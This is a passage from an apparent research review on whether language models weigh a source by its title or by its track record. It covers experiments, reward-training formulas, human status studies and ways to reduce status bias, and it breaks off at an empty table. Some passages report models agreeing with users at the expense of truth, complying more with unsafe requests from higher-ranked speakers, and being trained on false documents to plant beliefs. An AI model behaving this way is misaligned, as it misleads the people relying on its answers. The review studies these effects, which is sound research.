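Pradhan and Goley report that when the analyst was the only dissenter, impossible statistics added about 74 per cent as much influence as valid ones. They also report that the same models could usually find the flaw when they reviewed the analyst's claim alone. They conclude that models can detect fabricated statistics but do not use this ability when they combine sources.

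The results differ widely between the three scenarios combined in the pooled figure. The table averages Pradhan and Goley's results over the six models. The second column shows how often the models identified the specific flaw when they saw the claim alone. The later columns show the analyst's share of the influence on the model's estimate, across all patterns of agreement in the thread. All figures are percentages, and an equal share would be 25.

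| Scenario | Flaw identified | Method only | With valid statistics | With impossible statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer retention | 99 | 42.0 | 59.5 | 47.3 |
| Return on advertising | 8 | 64.2 | 76.7 | 78.8 |
| Disease prevalence | 78 | 65.2 | 73.8 | 79.3 |

In the retention scenario, where the flaw was easiest to see, the bonus for the impossible interval was less than a third of the bonus for a valid one. For Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4, it was one point or less. These models did take the flaw into account when they could detect it. In the advertising scenario, the models rarely found the flaw even when looking for it, so they could rarely have taken it into account. Only the disease scenario fits the conclusion well. Five of the six models identified the impossible correlation at least three quarters of the time when they saw it alone, but in the thread it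 gave the analyst more influence than a possible one did.

The two tasks also differed in their instructions, as well as in the number of sources. The review prompt told the models to look for statistical problems, which a colleague asking for an estimate does not do. Given that prompt, the models criticised every claim, including the valid ones. Some models did notice the problem in the thread. In the retention scenario, their written reasoning questioned the interval in 12 to 29 per cent of trials, but they still endorsed the analyst in roughly half to three quarters of those trials.

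These findings are about competence more than status. The analyst had little more influence when giving a technical description from the wrong field, with a method unsuited to the estimate, than when making a bare claim. The models apparently responded to signs of relevant expertise, which they checked poorly, rather than to impressive-sounding prose in general.

### Records in one field and claims in another

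*Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (Guan, 2026) tested how far six models would trust a good river forecaster beyond that one skill. In a fictional village, Oren and Teo forecast each week whether the river would rise or fall. Over twenty weeks, one was right 18 times and the other 10 times. The models then estimated, from 0 to 100, the probability of claims that one of the two had endorsed. The study measured how many points higher the models rated a claim when the better forecaster endorsed it than when the worse one did.

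| Model | New river forecasts | Natural causes | Spiritual causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8 | 24.5 | 0.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.8 | 22.7 | −0.1 |
| GPT-5 | 19.3 | 20.2 | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29.2 | 30.3 | 5.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 41.1 | 18.2 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |

The natural and spiritual causes were rival explanations of the same events, for example that a summer fever came from goat pens or from the spirits of a burial ground. Guan emphasises the gap between the last two columns, but the middle column is more interesting for the question of status. Forecasting a river requires no knowledge of fevers, yet five of the six models gave the better forecaster about 18 to 30 extra points in that column. In GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3, the record counted as much there as for new forecasts.

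In the theory's terms, these models treated a specific ability as a more general one. That may be reasonable up to a point, since both people live in the village and a careful observer of the river may observe other things carefully. But being right about water levels 18 times out of 20 is little evidence of being right about disease, and a 20-point advantage is large for such weak evidence. Only Llama gave the record almost no weight outside the task it came from.

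The near-zero figures for spirits partly reflect the models' initial doubt about spiritual claims. The models gave these claims a probability of 7 per cent or less when nobody endorsed them, and an endorsement can't add much to a claim that a model considers almost impossible. Guan therefore repeated the test with a prompt in which the model was a lifelong villager in a place where spirits exist. Claude Haiku, Claude Sonnet and GPT-5 still gave the better forecaster 25 to 27 extra points on natural causes and only 5 to 9 on spiritual ones, but the gap disappeared in Qwen.

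A source's own explanation of a good record can also undo the record's effect. The better forecaster credited his forecasts to a marked measuring post in some prompts and to a river spirit in others. His twenty-week record was identical, but crediting the spirit lowered his advantage on natural causes in every model, by 5 to 18 points. In GPT-5 the advantage fell from 11.5 to −4.7, so a man with 18 correct forecasts became less credible about goat pens than one whose forecasts were no better than chance. The description clearly changed the value of a known record, although a belief in river spirits is information about someone's methods as well as a mark of low standing.

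Guan also tested labels without records of accuracy. People in a 24-country study had found vague New Age statements more credible from a physicist than from a spiritual leader, by 0.64 points on a seven-point scale. The models rated the spiritual leader higher or the two about equal. When equally meaningless statements used physics vocabulary, most models rated the physicist higher. The test used only two statements of each kind, but the results suggest that these models give more credit to the speaker whose role fits the topic, whereas people gave the physicist more credit even outside physics.

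### A title against a contrary record

Most of these experiments vary either the label or the record, and none gives a source both a high-status title and a poor record in the same prompt. Zhang and colleagues' sources have no titles, neither does Guo and colleagues' "independent predictor", and Oren and Teo are just two villagers. Mammen and colleagues and *Who Do LLMs Trust?* attach expert labels to right and wrong answers, but they don't show the models how often each kind of source has been right.

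In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 4 E4B messages from other agents and varied the description of the source. In all three models, a stated track record affected the model's preference between answers more than cues to professional status did.

Expectation states theory predicts this order, but a reader who cared only about accuracy would produce it too. The theory also predicts that "professor" will still shift the answer when the sender's record is known, though much less when the title and the record agree, whereas a reader who cared only about accuracy would then ignore the title. Comparing the title's effect alongside a good record, a poor record and no record would therefore be more informative than comparing its overall effect with the record's.

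*AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (Zhu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) partly tests whether a record of accuracy outweighs the label, using larger models in a medical setting. The experiment gave three models 308 clinical cases, each with five possible answers. In one part, a clinician of a given rank endorsed an answer. In another, the clinician was always "the physician", and the prompt gave both the physician's and the model's records over nine earlier cases. The model's record was the reverse of the physician's, so if the physician had nine correct answers, the model had none. The table shows how often, in per cent, the model switched to the clinician's answer when the two initially differed.

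| Clinician | GPT-4o | Qwen3.7-plus | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical student, no record | 2.0 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| Domain specialist, no record | 12.8 | 5.8 | 14.4 |
| Physician, no record | 5.4 | 6.8 | 4.1 |
| Physician, 0 of 9 correct | 0.8 | 0.7 | 2.4 |
| Physician, 3 of 9 correct | 2.4 | 3.4 | 3.1 |
| Physician, 6 of 9 correct | 5.8 | 4.6 | 5.0 |
| Physician, 9 of 9 correct | 18.8 | 9.0 | 16.6 |

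The record affected persuasiveness more than the label did in every model. The difference between the best and worst records was 8 to 18 points, compared with 3 to 11 between a specialist and a student. The title "physician" alone was worth about as much as a record of six correct answers in nine. A physician who had been right three times in nine was about as persuasive as a medical student with no record, and one who had never been right was less persuasive than the student in all three models.

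Zhu and colleagues never gave the student a record, so we can't conclude that the title stopped mattering. A student who had been wrong nine times out of nine might have been even less persuasive. The mirrored records also complicate the result, because they changed both how much reason the model had to trust the physician and how much it had to doubt itself.

The models also gave little weight to a perfect record. If a physician has been right nine times out of nine and the model has always been wrong, the model should nearly always defer, but even GPT-4o did so in fewer than one disagreement in five. The model may have had good reason to discount its supposed record, since these models answered 71 to 81 per cent of the cases correctly without advice. GPT-4o's own reading of the case evidently mattered too, since it corrected 59 per cent of its wrong answers when the physician with the perfect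 record endorsed the right one, but abandoned only 12 per cent of its right answers when the same physician endorsed a wrong one.

When labels and records are measured separately, which one has the larger effect varies between models. In Zhu and colleagues' models, the record mattered more than rank. In Guo and colleagues' Qwen model, replacing the dog with a professor raised the log-odds by 1.46, the same amount as raising the predictor's stated accuracy from 5 to 95 per cent. In their Gemma model, the change to a professor had more than three times the effect of the change in accuracy. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different wording and sets of questions, but it suggests that a title can have as much effect as an explicit record in very small models.

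Measuring the effects of the label and the record separately doesn't show how they combine. Suppose Qwen were given a prompt in which a professor had been right 5 per cent of the time and a dog 95 per cent of the time. If the two effects added, Qwen would give their claims equal weight. If the record replaced the label, Qwen would favour the dog by the full 1.46. Guo and colleagues' measurements are consistent with both outcomes, and only a prompt that contains both the label and the record can distinguish them.

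## What training text and feedback teach about sources

If a language model gives a professor's claim more weight than a deckhand's, it learned to do so, rather than following an explicit rule, from the text it trained on, the replies developers gave it to imitate, or the ratings they gave its own replies. Researchers have demonstrated parts of this explanation in small or artificial settings, but other parts are still conjecture.

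### Two routes through pretraining

Pretraining rewards a model only for predicting the next word, and two kinds of text could make a source's standing useful for that.

In some training text, prestigious sources are more often right. Suppose a harbour authority's website and a stranger's post give different ferry times, and most other pages agree with the authority. A model that gives the authority more weight will predict those other pages better. It learns roughly how accurate each source is, and this should vary by subject, as when models favour the *New England Journal of Medicine* for health papers but not for computer vision.

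In the other kind, the text describes prestigious people as competent, or shows others deferring to them, regardless of the truth. The sentence "The professor said nine, so the visitor came back at" probably continues with "nine", and a model can predict that word without any evidence about the ferry. Novels, obituaries and minutes of meetings contain a good deal of such text. A model could learn status generalization from it because the people who wrote it were already doing it.

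GPT-4.1-nano invented stronger CVs for Harvard authors, which shows that models learn to link prestige with achievement, but they could have learned this from either kind of text. The experiments below bear on the accuracy route. The route through descriptions and deference is plausible but still conjecture.

### Learning which sources other text supports

In an early demonstration, *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on descriptions of 60 invented chatbots. Two invented outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, described each chatbot differently. For 40 of the chatbots, the training data also contained descriptions with no outlet attached, each matching one outlet or the other. The model then had to recall what the remaining 20 chatbots did.

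| Unattributed descriptions that matched TechNews (%) | Model's answers that matched TechNews (%) |
|---|---|
| 100 | 98 |
| 90 | 100 |
| 75 | 92 |
| 50 | 60 |

At 75 per cent reliability the model sided with TechNews nearly every time, as a reader who cared only about accuracy would. Its lean towards TechNews at 50 per cent may come from the outlet's name, which suits stories about chatbots, or from chance, since there were only 20 test cases. The experiment tested only recall. Berglund and colleagues also tested whether a model would act on the more reliable outlet's descriptions, but their early results were inconclusive.

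Models already have associations with a name like TechNews, so *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov et al., 2024) used random strings, or tags, as sources instead. The researchers gave famous people random aliases and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model to answer questions about them. The training data also included statements that linked each alias to a person, and each statement began with one of two tags. Statements with one tag always agreed with the answers, and statements with the other never did. In a second round of training, the model saw new statements under both tags, all of them true, and no questions.

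Afterwards the model answered questions about the new aliases better when the statements about them had carried the reliable tag. The difference was small but held up over 20 repetitions. It was larger in bigger models and shrank when the tags predicted agreement less accurately. So a model can learn from its training text that one label goes with useful statements, and then absorb more from later text with that label.

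One result fits this account badly. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues asked directly whom an alias referred to, statements with a brand-new tag did better than statements with the reliable one. They have no explanation for this, although the reliable tag did better when they merged the two rounds of training. The effect mostly disappeared when the tag came after the statement. This matters for real text because writers often put the attribution last, as in "the ferry leaves at nine, the professor said".

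How the model does this is unsettled. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) treats both experiments as cases in which the model infers from scattered evidence that a source is reliable. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also consider a more mechanical explanation, in which training on reliable statements and training on the matching answers happen to push the model's parameters in similar directions.

Later work found such preferences in models not trained to have them. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) wrote conflicting biographies of 1,000 invented people in different styles and trained Llama 2 7B on both versions. They then checked which version the model assigned the higher probability. It favoured the newspaper style over the novel style in 64 per cent of comparisons and over the social media style in 61 per cent. Scientific reports did about as well as newspapers, and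 the model favoured correct spelling over poor spelling in 60 per cent of comparisons. The facts were invented and each style appeared equally often, so the preference must have come from earlier training. In another family of models, the preference for newspapers over social media was stronger in larger models.

Li and colleagues think that models learn to favour whatever features mark text that agrees with most other text. To test this, they attributed conflicting biographies to two groups of invented newspapers and added biographies with no source. When the added biographies supported both groups equally, the model had almost no preference. When they mostly supported one group, the model came to favour that group on biographies of other people too. The same method removed the model's preference for newspaper style over novel style when support was even, and reversed it when nine in ten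 of the added biographies agreed with the novels.

This is good evidence that agreement with other text can create or overturn a preference. It doesn't show that the original preference arose the same way, and Li and colleagues point out that they ran no causal test in pretraining.

Agreement is also a poor substitute for accuracy. If fifty websites copy a university's press release, the university's claim agrees with most of the text on the subject, whether or not anyone checked it. Writers probably copy prestigious sources more than obscure ones, so a model that learned to judge accuracy by agreement would tend to give prestigious sources more weight than their accuracy justifies. This might help explain why the models that Ashkinaze and colleagues tested responded slightly more to a news site's popularity than to its reliability.

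### Web addresses and warnings as labels

In ordinary pretraining, documents often carry no explicit label of their source. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, added one by putting the website's domain name before each document. They left the names out for the last tenth of training so that the model would also work without them. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way matched the average benchmark score of a standard model trained on 50% more text.

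An address in the prompt could also change how well the finished model answered questions. The table gives its percentage accuracy on four sets of science and common-sense questions.

| Address before the question | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.6 | 43.2 | 54.7 | 48.4 |
| 4chan, an anonymous message board | 66.7 | 41.1 | 53.6 | 47.8 |
| Fact Monster, a trivia site | 70.7 | 45.7 | 60.9 | 52.4 |

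The Fact Monster address indicates what kind of page the model is continuing, and on a trivia site, right answers follow questions. The result therefore doesn't show that the model treats Fact Monster as more reliable than other sources, and the prompts contained no conflicting claims for it to choose between.

Gao and colleagues then replaced every domain name with a random string, and the average score stayed the same. The labels evidently helped by grouping documents together, which didn't require meaningful names. They leave open whether the model also learns which groups are worth more.

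*URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) gives some reason to doubt that web addresses help models by showing which documents to trust. In that study, a model trained with web addresses needed only 60 billion tokens (pieces of text) to reach the performance that normally took 100 billion, while explicit document-quality scores made no noticeable difference. If the benefit came from knowing which documents to trust, the scores should have helped too. But the scores measured educational value, which a model can probably judge from the text itself. Findings also differ on which part of an address matters. In *Beyond URLs* (2025), the domain alone helped less than the full address, whereas Gao and colleagues found almost no difference between the two.

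A warning in a training document doesn't necessarily weaken what a model learns from it. *Believe It or Not* (2025) describes training models on false documents, some of which opened with a notice that they were synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. When asked about the documents, the models easily recognised that they were untrustworthy. But clear signs of falsehood weakened the resulting beliefs only when the facts were egregiously wrong. The failure resembles that of the models that could name the source with the better track record but ignored it, except that this one happened during training.

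These experiments test what a model learns from separate documents. A status test puts two conflicting claims in one prompt, and models may get little practice at comparing claims this way. *The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark of how models judge information in context, points out that models often don't see several documents together in training, let alone several on the same subject. It is therefore an assumption that a source preference learned from separate documents carries over to conflicts in a prompt.

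*Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (2026) comes closest to testing how such a weight might carry over. Small networks learned to predict numbers from a few examples and a description of the underlying rule. Each network was trained with descriptions that were right 100, 99 or 90 per cent of the time. When that rate changed at test time, the networks still gave the descriptions roughly the same weight, because nothing in them revealed the change. Similarly, if professors were usually right in the text a language model learned from, the model might still give the title weight in a question about ferries, where professors have no special knowledge. This is only an analogy, because the networks in the study handled only numbers.

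### Rewarding agreement

After pretraining, feedback can change how much weight a model gives a source, even if the feedback contains no information about who is right. Guo and colleagues built a small transformer (the type of network behind language models) to study this in a fully controlled setting. It answered 800 artificial questions, each with four options, and a prompt could include an endorsement of one option by a "weak" or a "strong" source. The weak source was no better than chance, while the strong one was right about 47.5 per cent of the time, which justifies a log-odds shift of exactly 1 toward the option it endorsed.

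The network first learned to respond correctly to both sources, with a shift of 0 for the weak one and 1 for the strong one. Guo and colleagues then gave it a reward of 1 whenever it chose the endorsed option, whichever source had endorsed it and whether or not the option was right. As is usual in preference training, a penalty discouraged it from moving far from its starting behaviour. If *R* is the reward and β the weight of the penalty, the best policy for a prompt that endorses option *i* is

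π\*(*j*) ∝ π_base(*j*) × exp(*R*/β) if *j* = *i*, and π\*(*j*) ∝ π_base(*j*) otherwise.

Training raises the log-odds of the endorsed option by *R*/β and doesn't change the other options' probabilities relative to one another. With *R* = 1 and β = 0.6, the increase is 1.67.

That formula compares the trained network with the untrained one on the same prompt. An experiment on a finished model compares prompts with and without an endorsement, so Guo and colleagues connect the two with

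Δ = *A* + *B* − *C*.

Here *A* is how far the endorsement moved the network's answer before reward training, *B* is how far training moved its answer to the prompt with the endorsement, and *C* is how far training moved its answer to the same question without one. *C* is needed because all prompts share the same parameters, so answers to prompts without an endorsement drifted even though the reward training included no such prompts.

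The table works through a case with an assumed starting log-odds of −1 and an assumed drift of 0.4.

| | Weak source | Strong source |
|---|---|---|
| Before training, no endorsement | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Before training, endorsed | −1.00 | 0.00 |
| After training, no endorsement | −0.60 | −0.60 |
| After training, endorsed | 0.67 | 1.67 |
| Initial response, *A* | 0 | 1.00 |
| Training update, *B* | 1.67 | 1.67 |
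| Drift, *C* | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Final shift, Δ | 1.27 | 2.27 |

The weak source should produce no shift and the strong one a shift of 1, so both end up with an excess weight of 1.27. The experiment followed this pattern, with the trained network moving substantially toward the weak source's answers and even further toward the strong source's.

Equal rewards therefore make a model more credulous toward everyone without changing the distance between sources. The drift is the same for both sources on a given question, so it cancels when we subtract one shift from the other:

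Δ_strong − Δ_weak = (*A*_strong − *A*_weak) + (*B*_strong − *B*_weak).

At the best policy, the last bracket equals the difference in rewards divided by β. This kind of feedback widens a status gap only if raters reward agreement with high-status sources more than agreement with other sources. If they don't, the gap has to come from an earlier stage.

Drift can also make some questions look more open to suggestion than others. For options with a final probability between 0.1 and 0.9, the network's responses to the two sources had a correlation of 0.80 across questions. After the researchers added the drift back, the correlation fell to 0.32, so drift accounted for much of the shared openness among these options. But when they included all options, adding the drift back raised the correlation.

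The real models that Guo and colleagues tested show a similar pattern. They respond strongly to anyone, even a dog, and more strongly to a professor. But the researchers chose which stage of training to report because its curves looked like those of the real models, so the resemblance isn't independent evidence. They couldn't measure *A*, *B* and *C* in the real models because they didn't have the intermediate versions, and they say their experiment doesn't establish the cause.

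### Comparing stages of training

A more direct way to find the origin of a status effect is to test the same model at different stages of training. Vijjini and colleagues did this in their study of bosses and subordinates, using instruction-tuned and preference-tuned versions of both Mistral 7B and OLMo 32B. The gaps below are the success rate for higher-ranked speakers minus the rate for lower-ranked ones, in percentage points.

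| Model and stage | Gap in persuasion | Gap in compliance with unsafe requests |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| Mistral 7B, preference-tuned | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| OLMo 32B, instruction-tuned | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| OLMo 32B, preference-tuned | 2.9 | 0.6 |

None of the differences between stages is significant. Vijjini and colleagues conclude that these effects come mainly from pretraining and the conversation itself.

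The experiment can't show that pretraining produced the gap, because it includes no model that had only been pretrained. Instruction tuning might have created the whole gap. Its example replies, written by people or other models, could easily include a polite assistant deferring to a head chef. Testing the pretrained versions would show whether the gap existed before instruction tuning.

The lack of a significant change is also weak evidence that nothing changed. If each success rate came from 1,000 conversations, the change in the gap would have a standard error of about 2.7 points, so only a change of more than 5 points, larger than any gap in the table, would be statistically significant. The paper's comparison of model sizes also suggests how noisy the measurements are. It lists a Mistral 7B with the same pronoun and style figures as the preference-tuned version, but a persuasion gap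 of 4.1 instead of 3.8. If they are the same model, repeating the measurement changed the gap about as much as preference training did.

Two pairs also cover very little of what developers do. Preference training can use many kinds of ratings, and ratings of general helpfulness may rarely involve two people of different rank. A null result for one set of ratings is therefore weak evidence about a set in which raters regularly reward deference to experts.

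Tak (2025), in *How Language Models Form Social Impressions (and what that reveals)*, describes tests of how language models, including pretrained versions, form impressions of people. The tests used nearly 26,000 short invented events, such as a professor praising a student, and compared the models' impressions with affect control theory, a sociological model of how people judge an event from who acts, what they do and to whom. Most models based their impressions mainly on the identity of the person acting, and gave far less weight to the action and its recipient than the theory does. Training after pretraining shifted the impressions, but in no consistent direction. According to *Impact of LLM Alignment on Impression Formation in Social Interactions*, the models included several derivatives of Llama 3, with GPT-4 for comparison.

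A model that judges a professor's act mostly by the word "professor" would probably judge a professor's claim the same way. This is a conjecture, since seeing someone as good or powerful is different from believing that they are right about the ferry. But Tak's account is a reason not to assume that later training leaves a model's views of social roles unchanged.

### What raters reward and developers ask for

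Whether real feedback favours high-status sources depends on what raters reward. Guo and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Mrinank Sharma and others in which human preference data help explain why models learn to agree with users at the expense of the truth. That finding supports the general credulity seen in the small-transformer experiment more than a status gap.

Citations are closer to a marker of status. In *Search Arena* (2025), Mihran Miroyan and colleagues collected votes from people comparing chatbots that search the web. They tended to prefer answers with more citations, even when the cited pages didn't support the claims. Confident wording also seems to help. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues reported that raters in datasets used for preference training were biased against text that expressed uncertainty.

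Both findings are about the style of an answer. A model that learns to add citations and drop its hedges may still weigh two conflicting sources as it did before. The style could affect the weighing if prestigious sources are easier to cite convincingly, so that a reply built on a professor's claim earns better ratings than one built on a deckhand's. This guess is reasonable but would need its own test.

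Ashkinaze and colleagues surveyed 299 American users of language models. Most agreed that a model should change its answer more for a more reliable source, and said they would trust a model less if it didn't. The survey explained this principle with a clear example, but a rater comparing two fluent replies usually has no such help, and checking a source takes much longer than noticing that a reply cites one.

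Developers' published guidance only partly addresses the problem. The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 says that Claude might reasonably trust a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, and should be sceptical of content from low-quality or unreliable websites. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, its description of how its models should behave, say that quoted text, attachments and tool outputs have no authority to give instructions by default. That rule covers which instructions a model follows, so a model can comply with it and still believe any claim made by a professor. Anthropic's passage is about belief, but "well-established" and "low-quality" can refer to a record of accuracy or to a reputation, and it doesn't say what to do when the two conflict.

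### Examples that would strengthen or weaken the ordering

The table applies these findings to the professor and the deckhand. The calculated effects use Guo and colleagues' formula with β = 0.6.

| Training text or rating rule | Expected effect on the professor's advantage | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Many pages repeat professors' claims about sailing times, and few repeat deckhands' | Grows | Fine-tuning with invented newspapers |
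| In stories, deckhands give way to professors, and the text never reveals who was right | Grows | Conjecture |
| Raters give 1 point for agreeing with the professor and 0.4 for agreeing with the deckhand | Grows by 1.0 in log-odds | Reward formula |
| Raters credit any citation of a famous university without opening it | Grows | Conjecture |
| Unattributed sailing records agree with professors and deckhands equally often | Shrinks | Fine-tuning with newspapers and novels |
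| Raters give 1 point for agreeing with whoever made a suggestion | Stays the same, while both gain influence | Small-transformer experiment |
| Raters reward correct answers, and the two sources are right equally often | Stays the same | Reward formula |
| Raters reward correct answers, and the deckhand is right in 73 per cent of disagreements | Shrinks by 0.77 in log-odds | Reward formula |

The last two rows assume that the model has no other way to tell who is right, so its average reward for siding with a source depends only on how often that source is right. If the professor and the deckhand are each right half the time, siding with either one brings the same average reward, and the penalty for moving away from the starting behaviour keeps whatever preference the model already had. Ratings that are neutral about titles can therefore preserve an ordering that came from pretraining. Reducing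 that preference requires enough rated questions in which the professor is wrong and the deckhand is right.

The mix of subjects matters for the same reason. If raters reward correct answers mainly on medical questions, siding with the professor of medicine will usually earn a high rating, which encourages the model to give the title more weight on those questions. Those ratings don't teach it to give the title less weight on questions about the harbour. Including disputes about timetables, engines and tides would encourage the model to vary the title's weight with the question.

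## Ways to reduce the weight of status, and their costs

Sociologists have tried two main ways to stop an irrelevant status from determining whom a group believes. One is to show that the low-status member has an ability the task requires, and the other is to tell people that the status has no bearing on the task. The first has been more reliable in human groups. Both have close equivalents for language models.

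### What worked in human groups

Starting in 1968, the sociologist Elizabeth Cohen studied how black and white boys at American junior high schools worked together. In her first experiment, groups of four played a board game in which they had to agree on each move. She matched the boys for social class, height and attitude to school, and they had no reason to expect the white boys to play better. Cohen recounts in *The Effects of Desegregation on Race Relations* that the white boys still dominated the decisions.

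Cohen and Roper (1972), in *Modification of Interracial Interaction Disability*, then tried to raise expectations of the black boys before the game. The black boys learned to build a two-transistor radio and to teach someone else how. In one condition, each of them taught a white boy, who had first watched a video of his future teacher assembling the radio. Influence in those groups was close to equal. In another condition, the black boys had the same training but taught an adult administrator. The white boys saw none of it, and they dominated as much as in untreated groups. The black boys' practice and success made no difference when the white boys' expectations stayed the same.

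The treatment was strongest when the experimenters also explained that the radio skills were relevant to the game, although this made the less active of the black boys participate less. In the summer of 1972, Cohen ran a longer version at a school in Oakland, and the students still behaved as equals after six weeks. But so did students who had learned the same tasks in mixed groups without acting as teachers. Cohen mentions no untreated group, so the mixed teaching teams and the non-competitive classes may explain much of the equal behavior.

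Berger's arithmetic gives a rough idea of what such training should achieve. A skill with no stated connection to the game works through five links: a boy can build radios, that ability brings success with radios, people who succeed at one task are good at tasks in general, such people will be good at this game, and being good at it brings success. The companion path has six links. Two such skills count 1 − (.937 × .979)² = .158 in his favour, against .228 for the status disadvantage, so his overall disadvantage shrinks from .457 to .14. If he and his partner learn that both skills matter for the game, the paths shorten to three and four links, and his disadvantage becomes an advantage of 1.12.

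The theory therefore predicts that the strongest treatment would reverse the status order rather than equalise it. Building radios has little to do with playing a board game, so the experimenters were offsetting one unfounded expectation with another. That makes sense if the goal is equal participation, but a model that has to give the right ferry time needs true information about its sources, and a second unfounded expectation could make it wrong in the other direction.

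In a study of men and women that M. D. Pugh and R. Wahrman published in 1983, separating sex from the task did not equalise influence. Training both sexes to believe that the women were better at the task did, and the effect lasted until the next day, when each person had a new partner. In Berger's formula, a woman has to be better than a man to have an equal expectation. If both have shown the ability that the task needs, her expectation is .903 − .228 = .675 and his is 1 − (.097 × .772) = .925, so he keeps an advantage of .25. Stulac's statement that reading was irrelevant did seem to help, though the children also heard other instructions.

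For the professor and the deckhand, the equivalent is a prompt that gives both records on sailing times, say 180 correct out of 200 for the deckhand and 110 for the professor, and adds that medical training has no bearing on knowing sailing times. The information has to reach whoever judges the claims. If a junior agent works with a senior one, telling only the junior that it is capable would repeat the condition that failed in Cohen and Roper's experiment. A model whose internal numbers stay fixed also carries nothing over to its next conversation, so unlike the people who returned the next day, it needs the information every time.

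### Hiding who made the claim

The simplest remedy is to delete the names and titles. A model that never learns who is the professor can't favour the professor.

Hiding titles reduces a reader's accuracy more when the titles are better predictors of who is right. Suppose a professor of medicine and a deckhand answer yes-or-no questions, half about medicine and half about the harbour. Each is right 85 per cent of the time on their own subject and 60 per cent on the other's, and their errors are independent. On a medical question, both are right with probability .85 × .60 = .51, and they disagree with probability .85 × .40 + .15 × .60 = .43. A reader who knows their titles sides with the professor and is right 85 per cent of the time. A reader who doesn't has to guess when they disagree, and is right with probability .51 + .43/2 = .725.

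In general, if the two sources are right with probabilities *a* and *b*, the anonymous reader scores (*a* + *b*)/2. Hiding an informative credential therefore lowers accuracy by half the difference between *a* and *b*, here 12.5 points. The table gives the percentage of correct answers under three policies.

| Policy | Medicine | Harbour | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide both identities | 72.5 | 72.5 | 72.5 |
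| Always believe the professor | 85 | 60 | 72.5 |
| Believe whoever knows the subject | 85 | 85 | 85 |

Hiding identities is no more accurate here than always deferring to the title. The only difference is that it spreads the errors evenly over the two subjects. Hiding identities would reduce accuracy less for a model that knew something about the question itself, and not at all on a subject where both sources were equally good.

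Anonymity can be fairer to people who know more than their job titles suggest, a benefit that average accuracy doesn't measure. Suppose one deckhand trained as a doctor and is as good at medicine as the professor. When the two disagree about medicine, each is right half the time, but a reader who goes by job titles never believes the deckhand. Anonymity gives this deckhand an even chance of being believed, but it gives the same chance to every deckhand who knows no medicine, so people who need the right answer get it less often. Showing the trained deckhand's record would be fairer and more accurate than anonymity.

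Anonymity also makes repetition harder to detect, because without names or origins a model can't distinguish a copy of a claim from a second witness's report. Schuster and colleagues found that a second copy of a claim could reverse a preference for the government over social media. Some models use information about origins well when the prompt traces each message to an original observation. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, a second speaker who passed on the same observation moved GPT-5.4's choices by 1.3 percentage points, and giving that speaker a separate observation moved them by a further 75.0 points. For Qwen3.5-27B, the figures were 5.7 and 58.7 points.

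A better version of anonymity would replace names with neutral labels such as "Source 1" and still show which reports came from the same source. This would hide status without making ten posts from one account look like posts from ten people, but it would also hide the professor's medical expertise.

### Removing only the irrelevant attributes

In the example above, the best policy is to keep a credential when it is relevant to the question and ignore it otherwise. A developer could approximate this with a filter that deletes "Professor of Medicine" from a question about ferries and leaves it in a question about chest pain. If the filter deleted the relevant credential on one question in five, and the reader guessed in those disagreements, accuracy would fall from 85 to 82.5 per cent, which is still better than hiding every credential.

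It is hard to decide which attributes are relevant. A language model that does the filtering may have the same bias the filter is meant to correct, and treat a professor's title as relevant to more questions than it is. Some attributes are also relevant for reasons other than competence. A university affiliation is little help in deciding who is right about ferry times, but if the dispute is about that university's own research, deleting the affiliation would hide a conflict of interest as well as the prestige.

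A model can also infer deleted attributes from the text that remains. A first name suggests gender, and a technical style suggests education. GPT-4o-mini recognised who had written six of Howell and colleagues' papers. Removing the words "Harvard University" may therefore leave some of Harvard's influence in place.

### Supplying track records

A track record describes the particular source, so it avoids judging a person by the average of a group. A short record still leaves a reasonable role for the title. If members of a group are right at a rate *m*, and that fact is worth as much as *k* observed answers, then a member who has given *s* correct answers out of *n* has an estimated accuracy of

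(*km* + *s*)/(*k* + *n*).

If *m* is .60 for deckhands on medical questions and *k* is 10, a deckhand who has been right nine times out of ten has an estimated accuracy of (6 + 9)/20 = .75, which is still below the .85 expected of a professor with no record. After 90 correct answers out of 100, the deckhand's estimate is 96/110 = .87, above the professor's. The group average has half the weight in the estimate after ten answers and about a tenth after a hundred. A model that ignores the title after only a few good answers is also making a mistake.

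Records exist only for sources that somebody has checked. This favours established sources, and a source that nobody believes may never get the chance to build a record. Cohen worried about a similar cycle in desegregated schools, where low expectations kept black students from contributing and their silence then seemed to confirm those expectations.

A record can also become a new kind of status. In Guan's fictional village, most models trusted the better river forecaster about fevers as well. Children, by contrast, tend to generalise a person's expertise narrowly but their incompetence broadly, according to research that Guan cites. Developers can reduce the problem by giving models a separate record for each subject. That requires far more data, and a source with a thousand answers may have only five on sailing times.

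### Telling the model how to weigh evidence

Several models ignored records they could read. To test whether a prompt could change this, Zhang and colleagues ran three Qwen models on all 500 of their scenarios with five versions of the prompt, four of which added text just before the question. The table shows how many percentage points the models' choices moved when the two sources swapped records.

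| Text added before the question | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
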